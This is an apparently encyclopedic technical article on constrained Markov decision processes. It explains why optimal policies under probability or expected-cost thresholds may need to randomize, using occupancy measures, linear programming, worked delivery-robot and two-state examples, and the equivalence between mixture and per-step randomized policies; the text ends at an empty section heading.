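# Constraints whose best policy must randomize: probability thresholds, expected costs and the limits of a single reward

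## Constrained decision problems and policies that choose by chance

In a constrained decision problem, the goal is to find the course of action that does best on one measure while keeping other measures within set limits. An operator may want a machine to work as fast as possible while finishing the job at least 90 times in 100, or while keeping its expected energy use below a set level. Operations researchers have studied such problems since the late 1950s, and engineers now also use them to specify how a learning system should behave. When outcomes are uncertain, the best policy that respects the limits may have to choose between actions at random, which is never necessary in the same problem without the limits.

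### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, an agent, such as a robot or a network controller, is in some state and picks one of the actions available there. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The numbers of states and actions are finite unless stated otherwise.

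Rewards add up over a run, and most of the theory discounts later ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps endless sums finite, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy, written V, is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over chance in the environment and any chance in the agent's own choices.

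A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state and takes it at every visit. A per-state randomized policy fixes a set of probabilities for each state, such as 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, and draws a new action at each visit. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done, and may or may not randomize. For example, "take the slow route on every second delivery" depends on history but involves no randomness. Terms vary somewhat between authors. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) calls a policy stationary if its rule depends on neither the past nor the time, so the "stationary randomized policy" of many papers is the per-state randomized policy.

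An ordinary MDP, with one reward to maximize, always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, using costs, and the same argument applies to rewards with the sign reversed. In any given state, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. An agent that chooses its action at random gets a weighted average of these amounts, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Always taking the best action in each state therefore loses nothing. Remembering the past does not help either, because the future depends only on the present state. When two actions tie for best, mixing them is also optimal but does no better than either action alone.

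### The constrained problem and the two routes

A constrained MDP keeps the states, actions and transitions and adds further reward functions. The reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes r₀ for the reward to maximize and r₁, …, rₙ for the others, each with a threshold θᵢ. The problem is then:

maximize V(r₀) subject to V(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

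The maximum is over all policies, including those that use history or chance. A policy that meets every constraint is feasible. With n = 0 there are no constraints, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Papers on safe learning usually express the constraint as a limit on cost. For example, *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) maximizes expected reward subject to an expected discounted cost of at most d. Setting r₁ to minus the cost and θ₁ to −d turns one form into the other.

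Thresholds on probabilities fit this form whenever a reward can mark the event in question. If the agent receives 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the expected reward is the probability of the event. (Some events depend on the whole course of a run, such as never overspending a budget, and need more machinery, which a later section describes.)

The running example is a delivery robot that chooses once between two routes. The fast route has an expected payoff of 10 and reaches the goal with probability 0.80. The slow route has an expected payoff of 4 and reaches the goal with probability 0.98. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.90. In the notation above, r₀ is the payoff, r₁ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and θ₁ is 0.90. There is only one decision, so discounting has no effect.

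Without the requirement the robot would always go fast. With it, the fast route alone is infeasible, and the slow route alone meets the threshold with room to spare but earns only 4. Now let the robot take the slow route with probability q and the fast one otherwise. It reaches the goal with probability

0.80(1 − q) + 0.98q = 0.80 + 0.18q,

which is at least 0.90 exactly when q is at least 5/9. Its expected payoff is 10 − 6q, which falls as q rises, so the best choice is the smallest q that the constraint permits. At q = 5/9 the payoff is 20/3, or about 6.67.

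| Policy | Expected payoff | Probability of reaching the goal | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.80 | No |
| Slow with probability 1/2 | 7 | 0.89 | No |
| Slow with probability 5/9 | 6.67 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Always slow | 4 | 0.98 | Yes |

Randomizing thus raises the payoff by two thirds over the only feasible deterministic policy. For any threshold strictly between 0.80 and 0.98, not just 0.90, the best policy randomizes, with odds that depend on the threshold. The next section gives the general argument. The averaging argument for ordinary MDPs fails here because the robot must maximize its payoff among only the policies that satisfy the constraint, and a mixture can satisfy the constraint even when the policy in it with the higher payoff does not.

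Over 900 deliveries, about 500 parcels take the slow route and 490 of those arrive, while about 400 take the fast route and 320 arrive. That makes 810 arrivals in 900, or 90 percent. But once the route has been drawn, a parcel's chance of arriving is either 0.98 on the slow route or 0.80 on the fast one, not 0.90.

Constraints also make the best action in one state depend on what happens in runs that start in other states. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 under both. The constraint is V(r₁) ≥ 0. If every run starts on the left, the agent must never move. If only 60 percent start there, the other 40 percent each add 1 to the constrained total, so the agent can move in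 two thirds of the runs that start on the left and still meet the constraint. The best behaviour on the left changes even though the actions and rewards there stay the same. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, where one deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

### Where such requirements occur

Requirements of this kind are common wherever someone must promise a level of service or safety. Planners of a spacecraft landing may accept a small, stated probability of touching down on dangerous ground, then look for the trajectory that uses the least fuel. Much of the early demand came from communication networks. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput. In one such architecture, ATM, a user can get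 a contract that guarantees these bounds for the whole session, as long as the user's traffic stays within agreed limits.

Road traffic, robotics and online services raise similar problems. Szepesvári mentions a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a robot that must keep up a success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026) deals with roadside radio units that exchange data with passing vehicles. The operator wants them asleep as much as possible to save energy, subject to a limit on delay. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) adds robots that move near people, and online services with reliability targets. A team running such a service may have to stop releasing new software once it has used up its allowance of failures.

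A designer could try to fold such requirements into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each violation. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard this is. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99 percent of the time and avoiding an empty energy store 99 percent of the time. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With only the first two requirements, 2 of 49 agents met both and also did well at the main task. With all three, none of 343 did. The grid was coarse, so the result does not prove that no good penalties existed, but it explains why a designer would rather write down "99 percent" than guess a weight.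 These percentages are shares of time steps, whereas the delivery robot's 0.90 is a share of runs, so anyone who writes a threshold has to decide which they mean.

### Two origins

One of the subject's two roots is chance-constrained programming, a branch of mathematical optimization in which a constraint need hold only with a stated probability. Requiring it to hold in every case may be too expensive or impossible; a reservoir manager, for example, cannot rule out every flood. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. They split the problem into two steps, first finding the best probability distributions and then finding decision rules that come as close to them as possible. The "chance" in the name refers to the probability that the constraint holds; whether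 the planner should also choose at random is a separate question.

The other source is the theory of MDPs itself. In 1960, as Kallenberg recounts, d'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne each showed how to solve an MDP by linear programming, the maximization of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, pointed out the advantage of this method for problems with many side constraints. Dynamic programming, the usual method, works backwards and finds the best action one state at a time, which is difficult when a side constraint limits a total to which all the states contribute. In the linear program, the unknowns are the frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state, so a side constraint can be added as one more linear constraint.

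In the route example, let x be the frequency of the fast route and y that of the slow one. The program maximizes 10x + 4y subject to x + y = 1, 0.80x + 0.98y ≥ 0.90 and x, y ≥ 0. Its solution is x = 4/9 and y = 5/9. Because the robot decides only once, a frequency between 0 and 1 is the probability of choosing that route, so the program allows random choice without any added assumption.

Derman gave the topic a chapter of his 1970 book on Markovian decision processes, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point for the study of MDPs with additional constraints. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) then gave an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost under linear conditions on these frequencies. It removed the restriction in earlier solutions that each deterministic policy must settle into a single recurring set of states. Researchers now most often cite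 Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as treating a single controller with several objectives, who minimizes one cost subject to limits on the others.

### What is in dispute

Few people dispute the arithmetic of the two routes, but they disagree about what follows from it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. Szepesvári thinks constrained problems show the hypothesis's limits; the opposing view is that one reward is enough if each missed delivery carries the right penalty. A robot with many parcels to deliver might also avoid randomizing by taking the slow route on five trips in every nine, on a fixed rota. An operator might even prefer the certain 4 to the random 6.67, since Szepesvári concedes that in many applications randomization is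 "just too hard to sell" to people who will want an explanation. It is also unclear whether a learning algorithm that does not know the odds in advance will settle on 5/9 or keep switching between the two routes. Moreover, 90 percent over all runs may not be the promise anyone wanted. Gan and Mandal object that a limit measured only from the start lets safer runs make up for dangerous ones. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already reported that the only optimal policy under constraints on expected frequencies can break Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the remainder of a best plan is itself the best plan from the state the agent has reached. According to the same paper, constraints that apply to each run separately do not have this defect.

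## Why the best constrained policy can need a coin flip

The linear program for the two routes had only two unknowns because the robot decides once. An agent that acts over many steps is harder to describe this way because its actions in one state change how often it reaches the others. The method still works if the frequencies take time into account. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic policies. Without constraints, one corner is always best. A constraint can cut that corner off and leave the best remaining point partway between two deterministic policies, which the agent can reach only by randomizing.

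### The occupancy measure

The frequencies in question make up the policy's occupancy measure. For each state s and action a, it is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and P is the probability under the policy, given how runs start. The factor 1 − γ scales the numbers so that they add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. For a more concrete reading, suppose that each run stops after every step with probability 1 − γ. Then x(s, a) is the probability that the agent's last act before the run stops is to take action a in state s.

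Every expected total follows from these numbers. A reward r(s, a) arrives at step t with the probability in the formula and counts with weight γᵗ. Adding up the terms for each pair, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* does, gives

(1 − γ) V(r) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

with the sum over all pairs. This is linear in x. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its payoff lies halfway between theirs, and so does its expected cost or its probability of reaching a goal.

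The same totals are not linear in the action probabilities, because changing the probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent reaches other states. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the constrained problem is generally not convex when the unknowns are the parameters of a policy, so a search by small improvements can get stuck at a policy that is not the best. Using frequencies as the unknowns avoids this problem.

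### Flow equations and corners

Not every set of numbers that adds up to 1 is the occupancy measure of some policy. A robot cannot spend most of its time in a room that it rarely enters. The numbers must be nonnegative and must satisfy one flow equation for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The second sum runs over all pairs s′, a′. The left side is the total share of time spent in s. The right side adds the share from runs that start in s to the share from transitions into s. When runs have a fixed length, as in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), each time step has its own frequencies, and the resulting policy may act differently at step 3 and at step 30.

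Any nonnegative solution of the flow equations belongs to a policy, which one can read off by division:

probability of action a in state s = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches s, so its choice there has no effect. To prove that the division gives the right policy, Szepesvári substitutes these probabilities into the flow equations. The equations then have exactly one solution for the total time in each state.

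The proof can start from the occupancy measure of any policy, so for every history-dependent policy there is a per-state randomized policy with the same expected totals under every reward. An agent in a constrained MDP may therefore need to randomize, but it never needs to combine randomization with memory. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the corresponding result for very general state spaces, including continuous ones, and credits the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar.

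The solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, with flat faces and finitely many corners. A corner is a point that does not lie between two other points of the set. Suppose a policy randomizes between actions a and b in a state it reaches. Two other policies match it everywhere else, but one always takes a in that state and the other always takes b. The randomizing policy's occupancy measure lies on the straight line between theirs, so it cannot be a corner.

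Conversely, every deterministic policy is at a corner. Its occupancy measure is zero for every action the policy does not take. If that measure lay between two others, both would also be zero for those actions, so their policies would take the same actions in every state they reach and the two measures would be identical.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner. This gives a second proof that an ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy.

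### The effect of a constraint

In terms of frequencies, the constraint V(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ becomes Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)θᵢ. This condition is also linear, so it cuts the polytope along a flat surface and removes everything on one side, including some of the old corners. New corners appear where the cut crosses an edge of the polytope, between a deterministic policy that meets the constraint and one that breaks it. A new corner cannot belong to a deterministic policy, since all of those were corners already. Some corner of the remaining polytope is still optimal, but it may be a new one, and then the best policy has to randomize. For the delivery robot, the whole polytope is a single edge from "always fast" to "always slow", and the cut crosses it where the slow route has frequency 5/9.

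The full linear program is:

maximize Σ x(s, a) r₀(s, a)

subject to the flow equation for every state s,

Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)θᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Standard software solves such programs efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is computationally hard, as a later section explains. Writing the program down requires knowing the transition probabilities. It can still guide the analysis when they are unknown, and *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses the same formulation to derive its results on how much data a learner needs.

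The program also assumes that all the rewards share one discount factor, because the occupancy measure changes with γ. Without that assumption the problem can become much harder. Szepesvári cites a theorem of Eugene Feinberg from 2000, according to which even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when there are m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors. (Nobody knows an efficient method for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.)

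### The two-state example in full

Szepesvári's example has γ = 0 and the constraint V(r₁) ≥ 0. Moving from left to right earns 1 under r₀ but −1 under r₁. Under both rewards, staying on the left earns 0 and staying on the right earns 1.

Let β be the probability that a run starts on the left, and p the probability that the agent stays when it is there. The three frequencies are βp for staying on the left, β(1 − p) for moving and 1 − β for being on the right. The two totals are therefore

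V(r₀) = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp,

V(r₁) = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − 2β + βp.

The constraint holds when p is at least (2β − 1)/β. Since the payoff V(r₀) falls as p rises, the agent should stay as rarely as the constraint allows. If β is greater than 0.5, the best probability of staying is (2β − 1)/β.

At β = 0.8 this is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the payoff is 0.4. The deterministic policy "always move" earns 1 but is infeasible because its V(r₁) is −0.6. The only other deterministic policy, "always stay", is feasible but earns 0.2, half as much as the randomized policy. The ratio is the same for every β strictly between 0.5 and 1, since the randomized policy earns 2(1 − β) and "always stay" earns 1 − β.

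| Probability β of starting on the left | Best probability of staying there | Best payoff with chance | Best payoff without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When γ is above 0, the agent's move affects later steps, and the flow equations must account for this. Take γ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, and write x₁ for staying on the left, x₂ for moving and x₃ for being on the right. The flow equations are x₁ + x₂ = 0.64 + 0.2x₁ and x₃ = 0.16 + 0.2(x₂ + x₃), and the constraint is x₃ ≥ x₂. The solution is x₁ = 7/15 and x₂ = x₃ = 4/15, so the agent should stay with probability 7/11, or about 0.64, at each visit. It can move more often than before because the later rewards on the right offset part of the −1 for moving. Once γ reaches 0.5, they offset all of it, and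 the agent can always move.

### Dependence on where runs start

In the two-state example, "always stay" is optimal if every run starts on the left, and also if every run starts on the right, where the agent has no choice to make. Yet it earns only half the possible payoff when 80 percent of runs start on the left. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, then, a policy that is best from each state separately can be far from best for a mixture of starting states. (Szepesvári's notes name "always move" as the policy that is best from each state, but from the left it breaks the constraint.)

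An operator who misjudges the starting distribution can therefore choose a policy that is infeasible or wasteful. Suppose the agent stays with probability 0.75, which is right for β = 0.8. If 90 percent of runs actually start on the left, V(r₁) is −0.125 and the policy breaks the constraint. If only 60 percent do, the constraint holds easily, but the agent earns 0.55 when it could earn 0.80.

One way to avoid the dependence is to call a policy feasible only if it meets the limit from every initial state, as Luo and Pappas (2024) do in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*. In the two-state example, this rule would make the agent always stay, whatever β is, which can halve the payoff.

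The dependence on the initial state can also disappear when the totals are long-run averages instead of discounted sums. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that in its model, where the agent can get from any state to any other, the constrained optimum is the same for every initial state. Any finite initial stretch of a run has no effect on an average over infinite time.

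### The price of forbidding chance

Szepesvári also concludes from the example that an agent limited to deterministic policies can lose as much as the difference in value between the best policy and the worst. This is exactly true for every β between 0.5 and 1 if we compare only policies that meet the constraint, because "always stay" is the worst of them. If we ignore the constraint, the loss is smaller than the full range of payoffs. At β = 0.8, payoffs range from 0.2 for "always stay" to 1 for "always move", and the loss is 0.2, a quarter of the range. At β = 0.51, the loss is 0.49 out of a range of 0.51, or 96 percent. The loss approaches the whole range as β falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it.

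Without randomizing, the best payoff also jumps, from just under 0.5 when β is slightly above 0.5 to 1 when β is exactly 0.5, because "always move" becomes feasible at that point. A very small change in the starting distribution or the threshold can therefore halve the payoff of an agent that may not randomize. An agent that may randomize is hardly affected, because its best payoff changes smoothly.

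### How many states need a coin

A problem can have thousands of states and still need very little randomization. With n constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states, a result that Szepesvári credits to the third chapter of Altman's book. The proof is a matter of counting. The linear program has one flow equation for each state and n further constraints. A linear program that has a solution also has one at a corner, and a corner solution has no more nonzero unknowns than there are equations and constraints. Each state that the agent reaches uses up at least one nonzero frequency, for the action taken there. At most n are left for additional actions. (States that the agent never reaches drop out of the count together with their equations.)

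The limit therefore applies to additional actions. With two constraints, the agent may mix two actions in each of two states, or three actions in a single state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* states the result in this form and proves it for models with infinitely many states, as long as the states can be listed. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) extends the analysis to agents that act in continuous time.

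Beutler and Ross (1985) studied the case of a single constraint in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. They had in mind computers and communication networks, which process so many jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters, so they maximized the average reward per step subject to a limit on the average cost. They assumed that some particular state is reachable from everywhere under every deterministic policy. The best policy, even among those with memory, is then either deterministic or a choice between two deterministic policies by a biased coin at every step. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989), Ross proved that with K average-cost constraints it is never necessary to randomize in more than K states.

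Two policies are enough because a single cut creates new corners only on edges of the polytope, and the two ends of an edge are deterministic policies that differ in one state. Luo and Pappas found this structure in a practical problem where a transmitter monitors several changing sources and at each moment either reports on one of them over an unreliable channel or stays silent. It has to minimize the long-run cost of acting on wrong information while transmitting in no more than a set fraction of time slots. The best policy is either deterministic or a random mixture of two deterministic policies.

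The same count works for some problems in which chance enters through the objective. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximizes conditional value at risk, the average over a given fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst. Its linear program has at most two more independent constraints than there are states. One nonzero value belongs to an auxiliary unknown that must be positive, so at most one state can have two actions. Even one such state makes the best policy harder to find, because a coin can have infinitely many possible odds, while the number of deterministic policies is finite.

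These bounds guarantee only that some optimal policy randomizes in few states; when several policies tie for best, others may randomize in many. The bounds also don't limit how often a policy randomizes. A warehouse robot that randomizes at only one junction still flips a coin every time it passes through.

### When no coin is needed

The agent doesn't need to randomize if the best policy without the constraint already satisfies it, because the constraint then removes only corners that were no better. If the delivery robot had to arrive with probability 0.75 instead of 0.90, it would always take the fast route and exceed the threshold. β = 0.40 in the table above is another example. With several constraints, those that are slack at the optimum don't add to the need to randomize. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* sharpens the bound accordingly.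 If the constraints that bind at the optimum span r dimensions, the agent has to mix at most r + 1 deterministic policies, however many other constraints there are.

A deterministic policy can also be optimal when the constraint does bind, if the cut passes through an old corner. The delivery robot needs no coin at a threshold of 0.98, because the slow route meets it exactly. The two-state agent needs none at β = 0.5 or β = 1. With a single constraint, such matches are rare. Where the constraint lowers the payoff, an optimal policy meets the threshold exactly, since the agent could otherwise trade the surplus for more payoff. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so only finitely many thresholds can match one exactly, and a round figure like 90 percent, chosen for other reasons, will rarely be among them. In a large problem, though, some deterministic policy may do nearly as well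 as the best randomized one.

All this assumes finitely many states and actions. Beutler and Ross allow a continuous range of actions, and they remark that additional assumptions, which realistic models of queueing networks meet, can guarantee an optimal policy without randomization. A continuous state can also replace the coin. Suppose the delivery robot's parcels vary continuously in weight, and weight affects neither the payoff nor the chance of arrival. The robot could then send the lightest five ninths of parcels by the slow route and the rest by the fast one. Each parcel's weight would determine its route, and the averages would be the same as under the random policy.

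## Drawing a policy once or drawing an action at every step

An agent that needs to randomize can draw a new action each time it reaches a junction, which makes its policy per-state randomized. Or it can draw a deterministic policy once before the run and follow it to the end, which is called a mixture policy. Game theorists call the first a behavioural strategy and the second a mixed strategy. The two are equivalent for the delivery robot because it decides only once per run. When a run can pass through a state more than once, the two need different odds to produce the same expected totals, and even when those totals match, the totals of individual runs can be spread very differently.

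### From a mixture to action probabilities

Suppose a robot starts at a charging dock. At each step it can wait there or leave, and it can never return after leaving. Let γ be 0.9. The robot flips a fair coin before the run to choose between "always wait" and "leave at once".

Under "always wait" the robot spends all its discounted time waiting at the dock. Under "leave at once" it is at the dock only at the first step, which has a share of 1 − γ = 0.1. The occupancy measure of the mixture is the average of the two, so waiting has frequency 0.5, leaving 0.05 and being away 0.45. The division from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* then gives the matching per-state policy:

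probability of waiting at the dock = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 10/11.

So a robot that draws a new action at every step should leave with probability 1/11 at each step, even though the mixture gives "leave at once" a weight of 1/2. If it flipped a fair coin at every step, it would nearly always leave within a few steps and would spend only 9 percent of its discounted time waiting, instead of 50 percent.

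The reason is easiest to see if each run stops after every step with probability 0.1. Of 100 robots, about 50 draw "always wait", and all of these are at the dock when their runs stop. About 50 draw "leave at once", and 5 of them stop at the first step, before they get away. That makes 55 robots at the dock, of which 50 are waiting. In general, if the mixture gives weight αⱼ to a policy with occupancy measure xⱼ, then

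π(a | s) = Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ(s, a) / Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ(s),

where xⱼ(s) is the total share of time that policy j spends in s. A policy that visits the state often counts for more than its weight. The action probabilities equal the mixing weights only if all the policies in the mixture visit the state at the same rate.

The result also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5 the robot should wait with probability 2/3, not 10/11. A per-state policy therefore matches the mixture for one discount factor at a time. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, removed this limitation by letting the action probabilities depend on the time as well as the state. For any policy, however it uses the past, they define a new one that takes action a in state s at time t with the probability

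P(action a at time t | state s at time t),

computed under the original policy. They prove by induction that the two policies give every state-action pair the same probability at every time. Both start in the same state. If the pairs have the same probabilities at one time, the states have the same probabilities at the next, because transitions depend only on the current state and action. The definition then makes the actions match too. For the dock robot, the new policy leaves with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards, since any robot still there at the second step must have drawn "always wait". This policy matches the mixture for every discount factor.

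### From action probabilities to a mixture

The conversion also works in the other direction. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a formula for a policy that randomizes in one state s. The mixture should contain one policy for each action a that the randomized policy uses there, with weight

x(s, a) / xₐ(s).

Here x(s, a) is the frequency of action a under the randomized policy, and xₐ(s) is the share of time the agent would spend in s if it always chose that action there.

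In the two-state example, with γ = 0.2 and 80 percent of runs starting on the left, the best per-state policy stays on the left with probability 7/11, and the frequencies of staying and moving are 7/15 and 4/15. An agent that always stayed would spend 0.8 of its time on the left, and one that always moved would spend 0.64 there. Dividing the frequencies by these shares gives weights of (7/15)/0.8 = 7/12 for "always stay" and (4/15)/0.64 = 5/12 for "always move". An agent that draws once per run should choose "always stay" with probability 7/12, or about 0.58, while an agent that draws at every visit should stay with probability 7/11, or about 0.64.

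Denardo and colleagues split a policy that randomizes in several states into deterministic policies, removing one at a time. They start with any deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomized policy also takes. They give it as much weight as possible without exceeding the frequency of any of those actions, then subtract its share. This uses up the remaining frequency of at least one action in some state, so they switch the deterministic policy in that state to an action with some frequency left, and repeat. If the randomized policy uses m more actions than a deterministic one would, the procedure needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies.

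The previous section showed that, with n constraints, some optimal policy uses at most n additional actions. A mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic policies is therefore also optimal. Denardo and colleagues credit this bound to Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), and themselves add that the policies can be listed so that each differs from the next in only one state. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) uses the procedure to solve constrained problems efficiently, by first finding the best per-state policy and then splitting it.

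The split need not be unique. In one example from Denardo and colleagues, each run starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there forever, and the agent flips a fair coin between two actions at every step. An equal mixture of "action 1 in both states" and "action 2 in both states" has the same occupancy measure as this coin-flipping policy, and so does an equal mixture of "action 1 in the first state, action 2 in the second" and its reverse. In each mixture the two policies differ in both states, so a list that changes one state at a time must include a third policy with weight zero.

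### Two crossings

Policies with equal occupancy measures have equal expected totals, but their totals can vary differently from run to run. Suppose a robot reaches the same crossing twice in every run. Each time it can cross directly, which is risky and costs 1, or take a safe detour, which costs 0. If it flips one fair coin for the whole run, it takes the risk either both times or not at all. If it flips a new coin at each crossing, it can also take the risk just once. A robot with memory could flip a coin at the first crossing and do the opposite at the second.

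| Policy | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for the whole run | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A new draw at each crossing | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| A draw at the first crossing, the opposite at the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies take the risk with probability 1/2 at each crossing, so their expected totals are the same under every reward attached to states and actions, with or without discounting. But the probability of a cost of 2 is 1/2, 1/4 or 0, depending on the policy. The gap between a single draw and separate draws widens with more crossings. Over ten crossings, a single draw leads to ten risks in half of all runs, while separate draws do so in one run in 1,024.

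This matters when the requirement concerns the probability of a total. If the robot may incur a cost of 2 in no more than 30 percent of runs, a new draw at each crossing is acceptable and a single draw is not. If instead at least 40 percent of runs must be free of any risk, only the single draw will do. So neither method is safer in general. An operator who converts a policy from one form to the other must first check whether the requirement concerns an expected total or the distribution of totals. (What a single draw means for the runs that receive the riskier policy is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

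Derman and Strauch's result does not help here because their conversion preserves the probability of each action at each time, but not the probability that particular actions occur together in one run. It replaces the single draw for both crossings with a new fair draw at each one, which changes the distribution of the cost.

### Memory and Kuhn's theorem

The robot can reproduce the single draw exactly if it remembers what it did. It flips a coin at the first crossing and repeats that choice at the second, so the cost is again 0 or 2 with equal probability. This is a simple case of a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved for finite games in 1953 and Robert Aumann extended to infinite ones in 1964. The theorem applies to agents with perfect recall, which never forget anything they have observed or done. For any mixture of deterministic history-dependent policies, such an agent has a policy that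 draws an action at each step and gives every possible run the same probability as the mixture does. The reverse also holds.

To turn a mixture into a step-by-step policy, the agent keeps, at each step, only the policies that would have taken every action it has taken so far. It then picks each action with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight on policies that choose that action. If a robot took the risk at the first crossing, only "always risky" is left, so it takes the risk again at the second. The agent can ignore the environment's probabilities in this calculation because they affect all the remaining policies equally.

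In the other direction, the agent makes all its coin flips before the run starts, including those for situations that may never arise. It records the results and then follows them as a deterministic policy. For the robot that makes a new draw at each crossing, this gives four plans with probability 1/4 each: risky twice, safe twice, risky then safe, and safe then risky. The last two plans require the robot to know which crossing it has reached. If its deterministic policies may depend only on the current state, they must treat both crossings alike, and no mixture of them produces a run with a cost of 1. Denardo and colleagues cite a similar example by Feinberg, an MDP with just two deterministic per-state policies. In it, no policy that really randomizes between the two has the same distribution over runs as a mixture of them.

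For finite MDPs, Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved that a suitable rule for drawing an action at every step can achieve anything that drawing a policy once before the run can. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn’s Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, extended the equivalence between the two kinds of randomization to continuous sets of actions, in a model that needs no explicit order of play.

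Matching a policy that draws at every step can require a very large mixture of deterministic plans. A robot that flips a coin at every step forever needs almost no memory, but each infinite sequence of heads and tails is a separate deterministic plan, and an exactly equivalent mixture must cover uncountably many of them. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, note that infinitely many of these plans need infinite memory, because a machine with finitely many internal states cannot reproduce every pattern. If all policies must have finite memory, mixtures are strictly weaker than policies that draw at every step.

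For many requirements, though, the agent has to remember only a little. If the robot's state includes the cost so far, "second crossing, cost 1" and "second crossing, cost 0" become different states. The probability of ending with a cost of 2 is then an expected total, which the occupancy measure determines. Dividing frequencies now recovers the single draw, with the robot always taking the risky option in the first of these states and the safe option in the second. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to systems that must remain in a safe set throughout a run of fixed length with at least a given probability. It adds one bit recording whether the run has been safe so far. The best policy is then a mixture of two deterministic policies that depend on the time, the state and this bit.

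### How many policies a mixture needs

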